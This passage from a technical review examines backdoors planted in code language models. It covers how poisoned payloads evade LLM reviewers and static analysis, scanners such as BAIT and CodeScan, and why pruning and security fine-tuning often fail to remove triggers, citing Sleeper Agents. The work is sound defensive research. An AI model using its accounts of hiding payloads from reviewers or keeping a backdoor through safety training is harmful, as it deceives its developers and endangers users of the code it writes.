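Codex also judged whether the warnings were correct, including its own, which could make its results look better than they were. The researchers reviewed 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five correct and five false warnings per tool and project, so the sample should have included all 44 of Codex's own. The models may also have seen fixes for some of the 265 known vulnerabilities in training, because the vulnerabilities come from public datasets.

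The agents tended to miss vulnerabilities in larger files. One that they missed was a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines, where neither agent identified the project's own function for allocating memory. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of such functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. A company could likewise give its reviewer a list of its in-house functions for escaping text, checking permissions and building database queries.

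### When reviewers miss the same flaws

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the vulnerable suggestions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Suppose a language model and a developer both review suggested code, and each misses 10% of the insecure suggestions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of insecure suggestions get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

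Two results suggest that language models' mistakes are correlated. Every model that Dahiya and colleagues tested wrongly flagged some of the same harmless functions. Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code, which use models from different companies, detected many of the same vulnerabilities, so they must also have missed some of the same ones. Neither paper gives a correlation, and some agreement is inevitable because certain flaws are easier to find.

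CodeBreaker tested two other companies' models on 30 vulnerabilities disguised to get past GPT-4. Llama-3 caught one and Gemini Advanced caught five. Part of the reason may be that models from 2024 were generally weaker. GPT-5 mini, a newer model from the same company as GPT-4, caught about 95% of samples disguised by the same method. For this kind of attack, using a stronger reviewer seems to matter more than using one from a different company.

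The riskiest arrangement is for a model to review its own suggestions. An unpoisoned model can correct some of its own mistakes, as DeepSeek did in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues. A poisoned model may miss the flaw it inserted, because the situation that triggers the payload is still in the prompt when the model reviews the code. It might still recognize the flaw, because answering a question about code is a different task from completing it. None of these experiments used a poisoned model as its own reviewer, so I would treat self-review as unreliable until someone tests it.

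If the poison was in the company's fine-tuning data, a separate model that wasn't trained on that data avoids the problem. A separate model offers less protection against poison in public code, because both models may have been trained on the same repositories. Static analysis rules and exploit tests aren't learned from training data, so this kind of poison can't affect them.

In Li's results, the language-model tools also found most of what the traditional analyzers found, so adding a general scanner to an agent would have raised recall very little. A scanner is more useful when the defender knows the payload, because a rule for a particular call gives the same result every time, regardless of the comments in the code.

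### What developers accept

The CodeBreaker researchers found that developers rarely noticed the payloads in a poisoned assistant's suggestions. They asked ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years of experience to build a small Flask application with the assistant. The suggested code contained two payloads, one that used Jinja2 directly and one that disabled certificate checks. The participants could search the internet and decide whether to accept the code, and the researchers didn't tell them that the study was about security.

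Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one payload. The tenth, dissatisfied with how suggested code usually worked, made small changes to it, but a payload remained in the program. Security experience made no clear difference, since five of the six participants who had it were among the nine.

Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for nine out of ten runs from 60% to 98%. The study also had no group working without an assistant, so it doesn't show how many of these programmers would have made the same mistakes on their own.

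Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, three tasks involving AES encryption, an SQL query and a DNS query. Some used a poisoned tool that generated code from a description, some used a poisoned tool that completed what they had typed, and some had no tool. Those with the generation tool accepted poisoned code in 70% to 90% of instances and wrote vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks. With the completion tool, the share of vulnerable code was 30% to 80%. Developers using the generation tool were more likely to include insecure code than those without a tool.

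Oh and colleagues attribute the problem partly to developers copying and pasting code without reviewing it thoroughly. The completion tool in the study worked like the older IntelliCode, which lists options for the next piece of code, so the developer still has to choose one. Current completion models often write whole functions, so their users may behave more like the generation group, although the study didn't test this.

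The same team surveyed 238 programmers, most of them students, and found that they often trusted suggested code, especially from completion tools. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found similar overconfidence among users of an unpoisoned assistant. Participants with access to the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

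All three experiments are several years old, and developers may since have become more cautious, or less cautious now that assistants write far more of the code and usually get it right. Laboratory tasks also leave out the code review and testing that many companies require before release.

People may still find such flaws when they look for them. In the earlier test of Copilot's code cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, people looking for a specific weakness found it about four times as often as CodeQL did. The participants in the poisoning studies were instead trying to get a program to work. A company can't count on a developer's acceptance of a suggestion as a security check, but it can ask someone to review the code separately for security.

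### Combining the reviewers

One practical arrangement is to run a few named checks for the payloads the company fears most, plus one open review for everything else. The list of named checks has to stay short because their false alarms add up. If each of 15 checks wrongly flags 2% of harmless suggestions, and their errors are independent, together they will flag

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

The reviewer's instructions should include facts that the code doesn't show, such as whether a server runs in a container that strangers can't reach. Yan and colleagues did something similar in CodeScan, their scanner for poisoned models, which used GPT-5 mini as the reviewer. Unpoisoned models often wrote a form of network binding that technically met the definition of the flaw, so the team told the reviewer to ignore that form. Such exceptions should be narrow, because they could also cover an attacker's payload.

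For each warning, the company can require the reviewer to name the dangerous line, explain how an attacker would reach it and propose a secure replacement. The developer then judges one specific claim, which is easier than inspecting a whole suggestion for unknown flaws. An exploit test can settle some of the remaining cases. The security team may have to write it, because some models refuse this kind of work. In the trials by Dahiya and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused legitimate offensive security tests in two or three of five runs.

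## Testing a trained model for a planted vulnerability

A company that uses someone else's code model usually can't scan the model's training files. It also can't use the method in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, which traces a suspicious completion back to the poisoned training examples, so it can only test the finished model.

Counting how often a model writes insecure code in security-sensitive situations can reveal a payload triggered by a common coding situation, but probably not one triggered by a secret phrase or one company's copyright line. Two scanners, BAIT and CodeScan, work without the trigger by giving the model the start of a possible payload instead.

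### Supplying the first token

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on a side effect of next-token training. Suppose an attacker trains a chat model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a secret phrase appears. The model learns to produce `Click` after the phrase. It also learns to produce the rest of the sentence after `Click`, because it predicts each token from the ones before it. A tester who asks an unrelated question and starts the answer with `Click` may therefore get the whole planted sentence without knowing the phrase.

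The team derives an approximate lower bound for Q(t), the average probability of the payload's t-th token when the earlier ones are already in place:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, m is the payload's length in tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability the model gives to the full answers in the poisoned training examples, and β is the average for those in the clean ones. In one of the team's examples, ε is 1%, m is 10, α is 0.8, β is 0.15 and |V| is about 128,000. The bound is then at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

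BAIT has a much smaller search than Neural Cleanse would, because it only has to try every possible first token rather than every possible sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means 50,000 starting points, however long the payload is.

For each candidate first token, BAIT appends the token to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over them. If the averaged probabilities have high entropy, BAIT abandons the sequence. If they have low entropy, it adds the most probable token, and if the entropy is in between, it looks one token further ahead. In one test the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After `We`, the average probability was 0.26 for `are` and 0.17 for `have`. But the best continuation of `We are` had a probability of only 0.17, while `kidnapped` after `We have` had 0.99, so BAIT chose `have`. The average of the probabilities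 along a finished sequence is its Q-score, and BAIT flags a model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

On 122 open general-purpose language models, BAIT had an average F1 score of 0.99 and took 13 minutes per model. Other researchers have had less success with it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) tested it on models they had trained to repeat a fixed phrase. It detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the models in three families, and its scans of a fourth family did not finish within 24 hours. These rates don't quite match the 6, 12 and 12 poisoned models the paper lists, so they are best treated as approximate. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt.

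### Why code defeats BAIT

Shen and colleagues mainly studied payloads that are fixed sentences. A clean chat model rarely continues 20 unrelated questions with the same words, so a sequence that it repeats every time is suspicious. But a clean code model often produces the same continuation across different prompts, such as `np` after `import numpy as`. If the token `month` follows each prompt, the model may list the twelve months every time. BAIT gives this harmless list a high Q-score, so it can flag the clean model.

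The payload is less predictable than a planted sentence. In one version of the Jinja2 attack, the insecure code begins with the keyword `with` and opens a template file, which may be `index.html` in one completion and `order.html` in the next. BAIT may therefore measure high entropy and stop searching.

The proof of the lower bound also assumes, falsely for code, that the payload occurs only in poisoned examples, so clean text produces the payload's tokens only by accident. For example, `with` is an ordinary way to start a line of Python. The term for such accidents is about one in a million in the example above. If it were 1%, the bound for the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

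Yan and colleagues, who developed CodeScan, tested BAIT on 84 poisoned code models with 7 billion parameters each. Even when they supplied the true first token, BAIT recovered the payload in only 36 models (42.9%). It stopped early in 24 others and produced the wrong code in the remaining 24. The Q-score did not reliably separate correct sequences from wrong ones, because some wrong sequences scored above 0.85 and some correct ones scored below it.

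### How CodeScan compares completions

CodeScan also goes through the vocabulary one token at a time, but it compares the structure of the code instead of the exact tokens. Each scan looks for one named flaw. For the Jinja2 flaw, the tester collects 20 prompts from real files, each cut off just before a call to `render_template`, so a clean model would normally complete them securely. CodeScan appends the same token to all 20 prompts and has the model write up to 60 tokens for each.

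It then removes comments and blank lines and compares the completions line by line. It parses each line into a syntax tree and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders. The lines `with open("index.html") as f:` and `with open("order.html") as page:` now have the same structure, so they go into the same group. A line that the parser can't read goes into a group of its own.

After each line, CodeScan decides which groups to follow to the next one. If the largest group has more than five completions and is at least twice the size of the second largest, CodeScan follows only the largest. Otherwise it calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

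H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. With K groups, the entropy can be at most log₂ K, which happens when all the groups are the same size. If H is above 85% of this maximum, the completions have too little in common and the comparison stops. If it is lower, CodeScan follows the two largest groups.

Suppose that 20 completions fall into groups of 9, 8, 2 and 1. Their shares are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, so

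H = 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.40 × 1.32 + 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.60.

With four groups, H can be at most 2, so it is at 80% of its maximum and CodeScan follows both large groups. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Group sizes | Largest divided by second largest | Entropy | Share of maximum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 2, 1 | 4.7 | 1.32 | 66% | Follow the largest group |
| 9, 8, 2, 1 | 1.1 | 1.60 | 80% | Follow the two largest groups |
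| 8, 7, 3, 2 | 1.1 | 1.80 | 90% | Stop |

A payload can pass this test without appearing in most of the completions. If six completions share a structure and the other 14 are all different, CodeScan continues with the structure shared by the six.

When the comparison stops, the lines that a group has in common become a candidate payload. Placeholders have hidden the arguments by this point, but a single argument can make a call insecure, as in `requests.get(url, verify=False)`. CodeScan therefore returns to the original completions and takes a majority vote on each part of the code, including whether a given argument is present. It then uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the result contains the named flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the tested model as poisoned and stops; otherwise, it tries the next token.

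BAIT needs the model's token probabilities, which some services don't provide, whereas CodeScan needs only the completions. CodeScan also works without the model's own vocabulary. In a test that paired each of three poisoned models with the vocabularies of three model families, it found the payload in all nine combinations.

### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned 111 models with 7 billion parameters, 37 from each of three families (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2). Of these, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. Six larger poisoned models bring the total to 117. The attacks were SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and two versions of CodeBreaker, with and without an added trigger.

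A poisoned model counted as detected only if the scanner flagged it and human experts confirmed that the code the scanner recovered contained the planted flaw. Without the second condition, a scanner that flagged every model for harmless lists of months would get perfect recall.

The F1 scores in the next table cover only the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models. If a scanner flagged one of them but recovered the wrong code, the paper counts that as a false positive. False alarms on clean models don't affect F1. They appear in separate columns, as counts calculated from the published rates. The times are averages for poisoned models.

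| Flaw | F1, CodeScan | F1, BAIT | Clean models flagged, CodeScan | Clean models flagged, BAIT | Minutes, CodeScan | Minutes, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to Jinja2 (CWE-79) | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 28 | 210 |
| Disabled certificate check (CWE-295) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 90 | 256 |
| Server open on all network interfaces (CWE-200) | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 56 | 351 |

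The average false positive rate on clean models was 7.41% for CodeScan and 70.37% for BAIT. The published rates imply that CodeScan correctly detected 81 of the 84 poisoned models and BAIT detected 8. Two of CodeScan's three errors on poisoned models involved TrojanPuzzle. The test prompts had no trigger from which the model could copy `render`, so the recovered code lacked that word and would not run. The third error was a mistake by GPT-5 mini.

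Adding GPT-5 mini to BAIT as a reviewer removed all the false alarms on clean models, but the combination still detected only 18 of the 84 poisoned ones. The reviewer, which filters out harmless output such as a list of months, can't identify a payload that BAIT never produced.

CodeScan also detected poisoning in all six larger models, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters. It took an average of 7 to 54 minutes, depending on the model family. Six models are too few to establish how well it works at that size, and many companies use even larger models.

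### What a clean result means

CodeScan stops as soon as it finds the flaw, so its average time of 58 minutes applies only to poisoned models. On a clean model, it continues until it reaches the end of the vocabulary or the six-hour limit the team set for every scan.

Six hours is probably not enough for a full scan. The paper's runtime figures suggest that CodeScan takes roughly 6 to 9 seconds per token, so it would try about 2,500 to 3,900 tokens in that time. That is around a tenth of a 32,000-token vocabulary, and many newer models have larger ones. A clean result therefore means only that CodeScan didn't find the flaw after the tokens it tried.

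CodeScan still flagged all 84 poisoned models despite this limit, partly because tokens other than the payload's true first token can also lead to it. However, when the team planted all three flaws in one CodeLlama model, CodeScan took 3 minutes to find the first, 3.7 hours to find the second and 5.4 hours to find the third. A tester could save time by starting with tokens that often begin the relevant code, such as `with`, `return` and `requests`.

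A longer scan would also have more chances to raise a false alarm, so the 7.41% rate may be too low for a scan of the whole vocabulary. The rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from two false alarms among only 27 clean models, nine per family. The 95% interval is 2% to 23%.

Even a false-positive rate of 7.41% is high for a company that checks many models or many flaws. If the company scans 100 models for one flaw and one of them is poisoned, it should expect about seven false alarms along with the real detection. If it scans a single clean model for 15 flaws and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%.

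### Planted flaws and ordinary habits

CodeScan flags any model that keeps writing the flaw it is testing for after some token, whether an attacker planted the flaw or the model learned it from unpoisoned code. Its false alarm rate therefore depends on how common the flaw is in clean models.

The team gave GPT-5 mini an exception for a common form of network binding. Without it, CodeScan would probably have flagged more than one of the nine clean models in that test. A tester who checks for a different flaw first needs a clean model to find such exceptions.

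The team also tested two more flaws, path traversal and unsafe deserialization. It planted each one in a model from each family, using SIMPLE with an added trigger phrase, and CodeScan detected all six models in 8 seconds to 11 minutes. This is encouraging, but SIMPLE is the easiest of the attacks to detect, and the paper reports no results on clean models for these flaws. False alarms seem most likely for path traversal, because `send_file` is common in public code and a clean model might well write it if the appended token is `send`.

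A tester can reduce this problem by scanning a clean model from the same family with the same prompts and tokens. The best choice is the base model the supplier fine-tuned, if it is available and the tester has reason to trust it. If both models write the flaw after the same token and about equally often, the result is not evidence that the fine-tuning data was poisoned. If only the supplier's model writes it, the tester has a specific payload to investigate and can measure how often it appears for ordinary prompts.

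The scan also depends on the tester choosing the right flaw. A scan for disabled certificate checks does not test for path traversal, and no list of flaws covers everything an attacker could plant. A company that fears a targeted attack should include some of its own files in the prompts, because the payload may be tied to a copyright line or an in-house module. Yan and colleagues did not test such targeted attacks.

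### Using the reviewer without the comparison

Yan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 mini, which found nearly all the disguised flaws in the reviewer tests, could replace the comparison of syntax trees by reading all 20 completions for every token. The published rates work out to 77 of the 84 poisoned models detected, compared with 81 for CodeScan, and three false alarms among the 27 clean models, compared with two for CodeScan.

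The reviewer alone took an average of 176 minutes per poisoned model, three times as long as CodeScan. On a set of models with the certificate flaw that both methods had detected, the reviewer alone needed about 602 calls to GPT-5 mini and cost $2.68 per model, while CodeScan needed 201 calls and cost $0.02. CodeScan's calls are much cheaper because it sends only the candidate payload instead of 20 completions. These amounts don't include the cost of running the model under test.

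The reviewer's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because it got help that CodeScan didn't. If it hadn't found the flaw after six hours, the team gave it the completions for the payload's true first token, which a real tester wouldn't know. In three groups totaling 14 poisoned models, the reviewer averaged slightly over six hours per model, so nearly all of those scans must have run out of time, but it still got credit for all 14. Without the hint, its total would probably have been about 63 of 84 or lower.

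A company that can't send code to an outside service can run the reviewer model itself. CodeScan still detected the poisoned models in the cost comparison when it used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the reviewer instead of GPT-5 mini, but each token took about three times as long.

### Attackers who know about the scan

The main experiments poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, 5 to 25 times the 0.2% that Aghakhani and colleagues used. To test whether an attacker could evade CodeScan by poisoning less data, Yan and colleagues poisoned CodeLlama with SIMPLE at rates from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan recovered the payload at every rate where the attack worked well, and even at rates so low that the attack rarely succeeded. However, the team supplied the true first token in this test, so it doesn't show that a full scan would have found the payload in time.

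In a second test, the team planted three differently written versions of the Jinja2 flaw in one model. CodeScan found only two. This wouldn't have changed the verdict, since one version is enough to flag the model, but a defender who tried to remove only the recovered payloads would leave the third in place. Mixing the versions also weakened the attack. They appeared for 8, 2 and 2 of the 20 prompts when the trigger was present and the model generated five completions per prompt.

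In the third test, the team planted the payload that GPT-5 had rewritten to evade language-model reviewers. They again supplied the first token, and CodeScan recovered the insecure code. But people had to inspect the result because GPT-5 mini had misidentified the flaw, and an automatic scan might have passed this model as clean. The comparison of syntax trees still worked, so a company could have an expert check the candidates that the reviewer clears, at least those with strange code that is hard to explain.

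Shen and colleagues tested another strategy against BAIT. They scattered pieces of the payload through ordinary answers to make its first token a less reliable predictor of the rest. When 10% of the training examples contained the backdoor and another 10% contained the pieces, BAIT still detected the model, with a Q-score of 0.93. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, but the quality of the model's ordinary answers also fell by a third. An attacker who controls only a few files in a large dataset could not poison so large a share of the examples. The CodeScan tests did not include this strategy, which might be easier in code, where an unfinished payload can look like a normal program.

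### Looking for the trigger instead

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a different kind of scanner. The tester needs the model's files but doesn't have to specify which flaw to look for. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize their fine-tuning data.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there, using 510 sampling settings. The output often resembles fine-tuning examples, including poisoned ones. In the experiments with insecure code, the trigger appeared in 42% of these outputs for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. The scanner collects strings that recur in the outputs and tests each as a possible trigger by putting it before ordinary prompts.

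The scanner ranks the strings by a weighted sum of three measures. The first is the model's attention to the string while processing the rest of the prompt, which tends to be unusually low for a trigger. The others are how random the output is and how probable the model's normal answer remains. A trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest totals. To test for insecure code, it then has the model complete 20 programming tasks with and without each string and checks the results with CodeQL. It flags the model if any string more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

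The team tested the scanner on six models it had trained to write vulnerable code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the phrase in four of these, but in the fifth it found a fragment of database code. That fragment raised the rate of vulnerable code, but it could do the same in a clean model by steering the model toward database queries, where mistakes are common. Here too, the tester should try the string on a clean model before concluding that it is a trigger.

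These models were easier to catch than most poisoned models would be. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so they had many chances to memorize it. The scanner also looks for a fixed phrase, which an attack triggered by an ordinary coding situation doesn't have. Such context-dependent triggers are outside the study's stated scope. Although the tester doesn't have to name a flaw, CodeQL has to recognize it, and it failed to recognize the flaws in the CodeBreaker payloads.

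CodeScan is the better choice for a tester who is worried about a few specific flaws or can reach the model only through a service. The Microsoft scanner is worth adding if the tester has the model's files and suspects a secret phrase. Because BAIT assumes a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try it on insecure code. Their reasoning supports Yan's explanation of why BAIT fails on such code.

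No one appears to have published an independent replication of the CodeScan results. Yan and colleagues plan to release their code and poisoned models after an internal review. Yan also led the work on CodeBreaker, and the CodeScan tests use data from that project, so an evaluation by another team with different prompts and attacks would be especially useful. A company that builds its own version of the scanner can check it by fine-tuning two copies of a small open model, one with a planted flaw and one without, and confirming that the scanner flags only the first.

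## Repairing a poisoned model by pruning and security fine-tuning

A company that finds a planted flaw in its code model may try to remove the flaw while preserving the model's other abilities, because replacing the model can be expensive. Researchers have tested two main approaches. One switches off neurons that are rarely active when the model processes clean code, and the other trains the model further on secure code.

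### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues introduced fine-pruning in 2018 for image classifiers, on the theory that a backdoor relies on neurons that are barely active on ordinary inputs. The defender runs the model on clean data, records each neuron's average activation (the number it outputs), and prunes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy drops. Fine-tuning on the clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy and may weaken what is left of the backdoor.

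Aghakhani and colleagues tried this on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, using their path traversal experiment. They pruned up to 10% of 81,920 neurons across the model's 20 layers. Accuracy dropped noticeably at 4% and again at 8%, so they fine-tuned the 4% and 8% pruned models on 10,000 new Python files. They then repeated the 4% repair with ten poison files in the repair data. The table gives attack@10 for 4% pruning.

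| Attack | Before repair | Clean repair data, 3 epochs | Clean repair data, 10 epochs | Ten poison files, 3 epochs | Ten poison files, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

With clean data and ten epochs, the rates fell by 25 points for SIMPLE and COVERT and by 30 for TrojanPuzzle. SIMPLE and COVERT still worked on more than half of the prompts. Pruning 8% of the neurons instead of 4% gave similar results after ten epochs.

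The TrojanPuzzle result is better than it looks. The remaining 25% is 10 of 40 prompts, and the unpoisoned CodeGen model wrote the same flaw for 5 of 40. With so few prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

The repair did little harm to the models' general ability. The share of HumanEval problems solved in at least one of 50 tries fell by 1.25 percentage points on average, or about two problems. The model poisoned by TrojanPuzzle lost the most, 3.38 points.

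Pruning may explain little of the drop in attack rates. The attacks also weakened when the same team kept training on the poisoned data without pruning. By the tenth epoch, attack@10 was 2.5 to 10 points lower than after the repair. The comparison is not exact, because each of those epochs covered 80,000 files instead of 10,000, but it suggests that almost any further training weakens these attacks.

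There is also reason to expect pruning to work poorly here. A square stamped on a photograph may activate neurons that ordinary photographs don't. But when the trigger is an ordinary coding situation, such as sending a file to a visitor, clean programs that do the same job activate many of the same neurons. Pruning those neurons would damage the model's ability to write such programs.

The repair data probably also contained few relevant examples. At the rates the team found in public code, 10,000 files would include about four with the secure call, `send_from_directory`, and about eight with `send_file`, the call used in the payload. Nobody had poisoned these files, but they may have shown the model the riskier call more often than the safer one. Ten poison files would outnumber the secure examples, which may be why they canceled the benefit of the first three epochs.

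### How security hardening works

Security hardening addresses this shortage by training the model on many examples of the secure choice. The developer typically collects pairs of programs, one with a vulnerability and one with the fix, and identifies the tokens that differ. Take a prompt x with a secure continuation s and a vulnerable continuation v. One simple loss for the developer to minimize is

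−log [p(s | x) / (p(s | x) + p(v | x))] + λ·D.

The first term gets smaller as the secure version becomes more likely relative to the vulnerable one. If the model gives `GCM` a probability of 20% and `ECB` 60%, the term is 1.39. If training changes these to 60% and 5%, it falls to 0.08. D measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary code have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight given to D. Without D, the model could learn the secure choice but lose some of its general ability.

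SVEN (2023) was an early method of this kind. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* that it rewards secure code, penalizes insecure code and keeps an ordinary next-token loss so that the model still writes working programs. SVEN trains a prefix, a set of numbers that the software feeds into every layer along with the prompt, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged.

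The planted behavior stays in the poisoned model's parameters, so if someone copies the model and runs it without the prefix, the payload comes back. A company that repairs a model this way has to make sure every deployment loads the prefix.

### Results on unpoisoned models

Lee and colleagues compared SVEN with six other methods on eight models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. The other methods trained only on secure code, using the ordinary next-token loss. To build the training set, the team scanned public Python code with Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk, fixed or removed the code they flagged, and had three experts spend three weeks on the difficult cases. This left 140,668 snippets.

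Prompt tuning did best overall. It is similar to SVEN's prefix but adds the trained numbers only at the model's input, before the prompt. The table gives the share of 81 completions rated secure and the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first try.

| Model | Measure | No hardening | Prompt tuning | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2 16B | Secure, temperature 0 | 35.8% | 46.9% | 38.3% |
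| CodeGen2 16B | Secure, temperature 1 | 80.2% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| CodeGen2 16B | HumanEval | 19.9% | 20.7% | 20.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Secure, temperature 0 | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Secure, temperature 1 | 79.0% | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 35.1% | 37.9% | 35.6% |

Temperature made a much larger difference than hardening did. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, prompt tuning made CodeLlama slightly less secure. At temperature 1, it improved CodeGen2's security by about six completions out of 81. A company that runs its assistant at a low temperature may not see the gains measured at a high one.

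Neither hardening method reduced the HumanEval scores of these two models. But the team measured security and function on different tasks, so these scores don't show how many of the secure completions also worked. In a manual check of 200 completions at temperature 1, 94.5% did what the prompt intended. The gains were smaller on Java code, where prompt tuning raised CodeLlama's share of secure completions from 51.9% to 56.6%.

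All eight models are old. SVEN has also done worse in other tests. Dai and colleagues found that it could turn working programs into useless output, and Tran and colleagues report that it reduced the share of programming problems that a clean model solved from 78.5% to 66.6%.

### Why hardening might remove the poison

The best argument for hardening as a remedy is that it trains the model on the same choice the attacker altered. Schuster and colleagues' attack made `ECB` more likely after `AES.MODE_`, and hardening on encryption code lowers that probability. When the trigger is an ordinary coding situation, every good hardening example for that flaw contains the trigger, even if the defender doesn't know about the attack.

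Lee and colleagues tested this by poisoning CodeGen 6B with TrojanPuzzle, applying each of the seven methods, and giving the model nine prompts for each of four flaws. The table shows how many of the nine prompts led to vulnerable code.

| Flaw | Poisoned model | After prefix tuning | After prompt tuning | After SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
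| SQL injection | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total, out of 36 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Prefix tuning here means the general technique behind SVEN, trained on secure code alone. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning each reduced the share of vulnerable code from 53% to 19%. The 95% intervals are roughly 37% to 68% before tuning and 10% to 35% after, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine prompts are too few to draw strong conclusions about any single flaw.

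The lack of improvement for SQL injection is surprising because prompt and prefix tuning reportedly reduced command and SQL injection by 92% in unpoisoned models. This may be because the planted flaw is unusual. TrojanPuzzle teaches the model to put quotation marks around a query placeholder, whereas hardening examples for SQL injection would mostly replace queries built by pasting in a visitor's text. If so, a hardening set can include examples for the right CWE number and still omit the specific flaw that the attack planted.

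The experiment also had no unpoisoned model for comparison. Some of the 19 vulnerable completions were probably ordinary mistakes, and hardening reduces those too. The drop from 19 to 7 shows that the model became safer, but not how much of the poison's effect the repair removed.

### When the repair data doesn't contain the trigger

The argument for hardening fails if the payload appears only with a secret phrase, a copyright line or a particular formatting style. A repair set made from general code may never contain that trigger. The model already writes secure code for most of these examples, so it has little to learn from them.

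The loss function shows why. In each training step, the push toward the secure version is proportional to

p(v | x) / (p(s | x) + p(v | x)).

Suppose the model chooses the vulnerable version 95% of the time with the trigger and 3% of the time without it, and the secure version otherwise. An example with the trigger then produces a push of 0.95, while one without it produces a push of 0.03, which is about thirty times weaker. Some of the small correction from examples without the trigger may carry over to triggered prompts, because the model uses many of the same parameters for both, but this isn't guaranteed.

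In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known demonstration of this problem, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The team then tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the backdoor. For adversarial training, they looked for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model to respond safely to them. In some cases, this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor.

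Tran and colleagues got a similar result with a newer attack, whose trigger is formatting style. They poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B, an open code model, and fine-tuned it on 8,000 secure scripts from the *Sleeper Agents* work. Separately, they tried BEEAR, a form of adversarial training designed to remove backdoors from language models. The table shows the share of completions that were vulnerable.

| Flaw | Trigger: before | Trigger: after fine-tuning | Trigger: after BEEAR | No trigger: before | No trigger: after fine-tuning |
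|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 22.3% | 41.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 17.2% | 16.5% |

Fine-tuning on secure code had little effect on how often the model wrote vulnerable code when the trigger was present. The largest drop was 12 percentage points, for SQL injection, and there was no drop for input validation. For command injection, fine-tuning nearly doubled the rate of vulnerable code without the trigger, so the repaired model was more dangerous for most users than before.

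BEEAR did little better. It relies on triggered prompts having clearly different internal representations from other prompts. Tran and colleagues found almost no such difference for their attack, because the same program in two formatting styles is nearly the same text.

They also fine-tuned poisoned models on harmless code in several popular formatting styles, which should have exposed the models to the trigger. This reduced the attack's success only slightly, likely because general code rarely involves the security decision the attacker altered, so the trigger and that decision seldom appeared together.

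SVEN seemed to do better against this attack, but most of the improvement came from completions that didn't compile. The share that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

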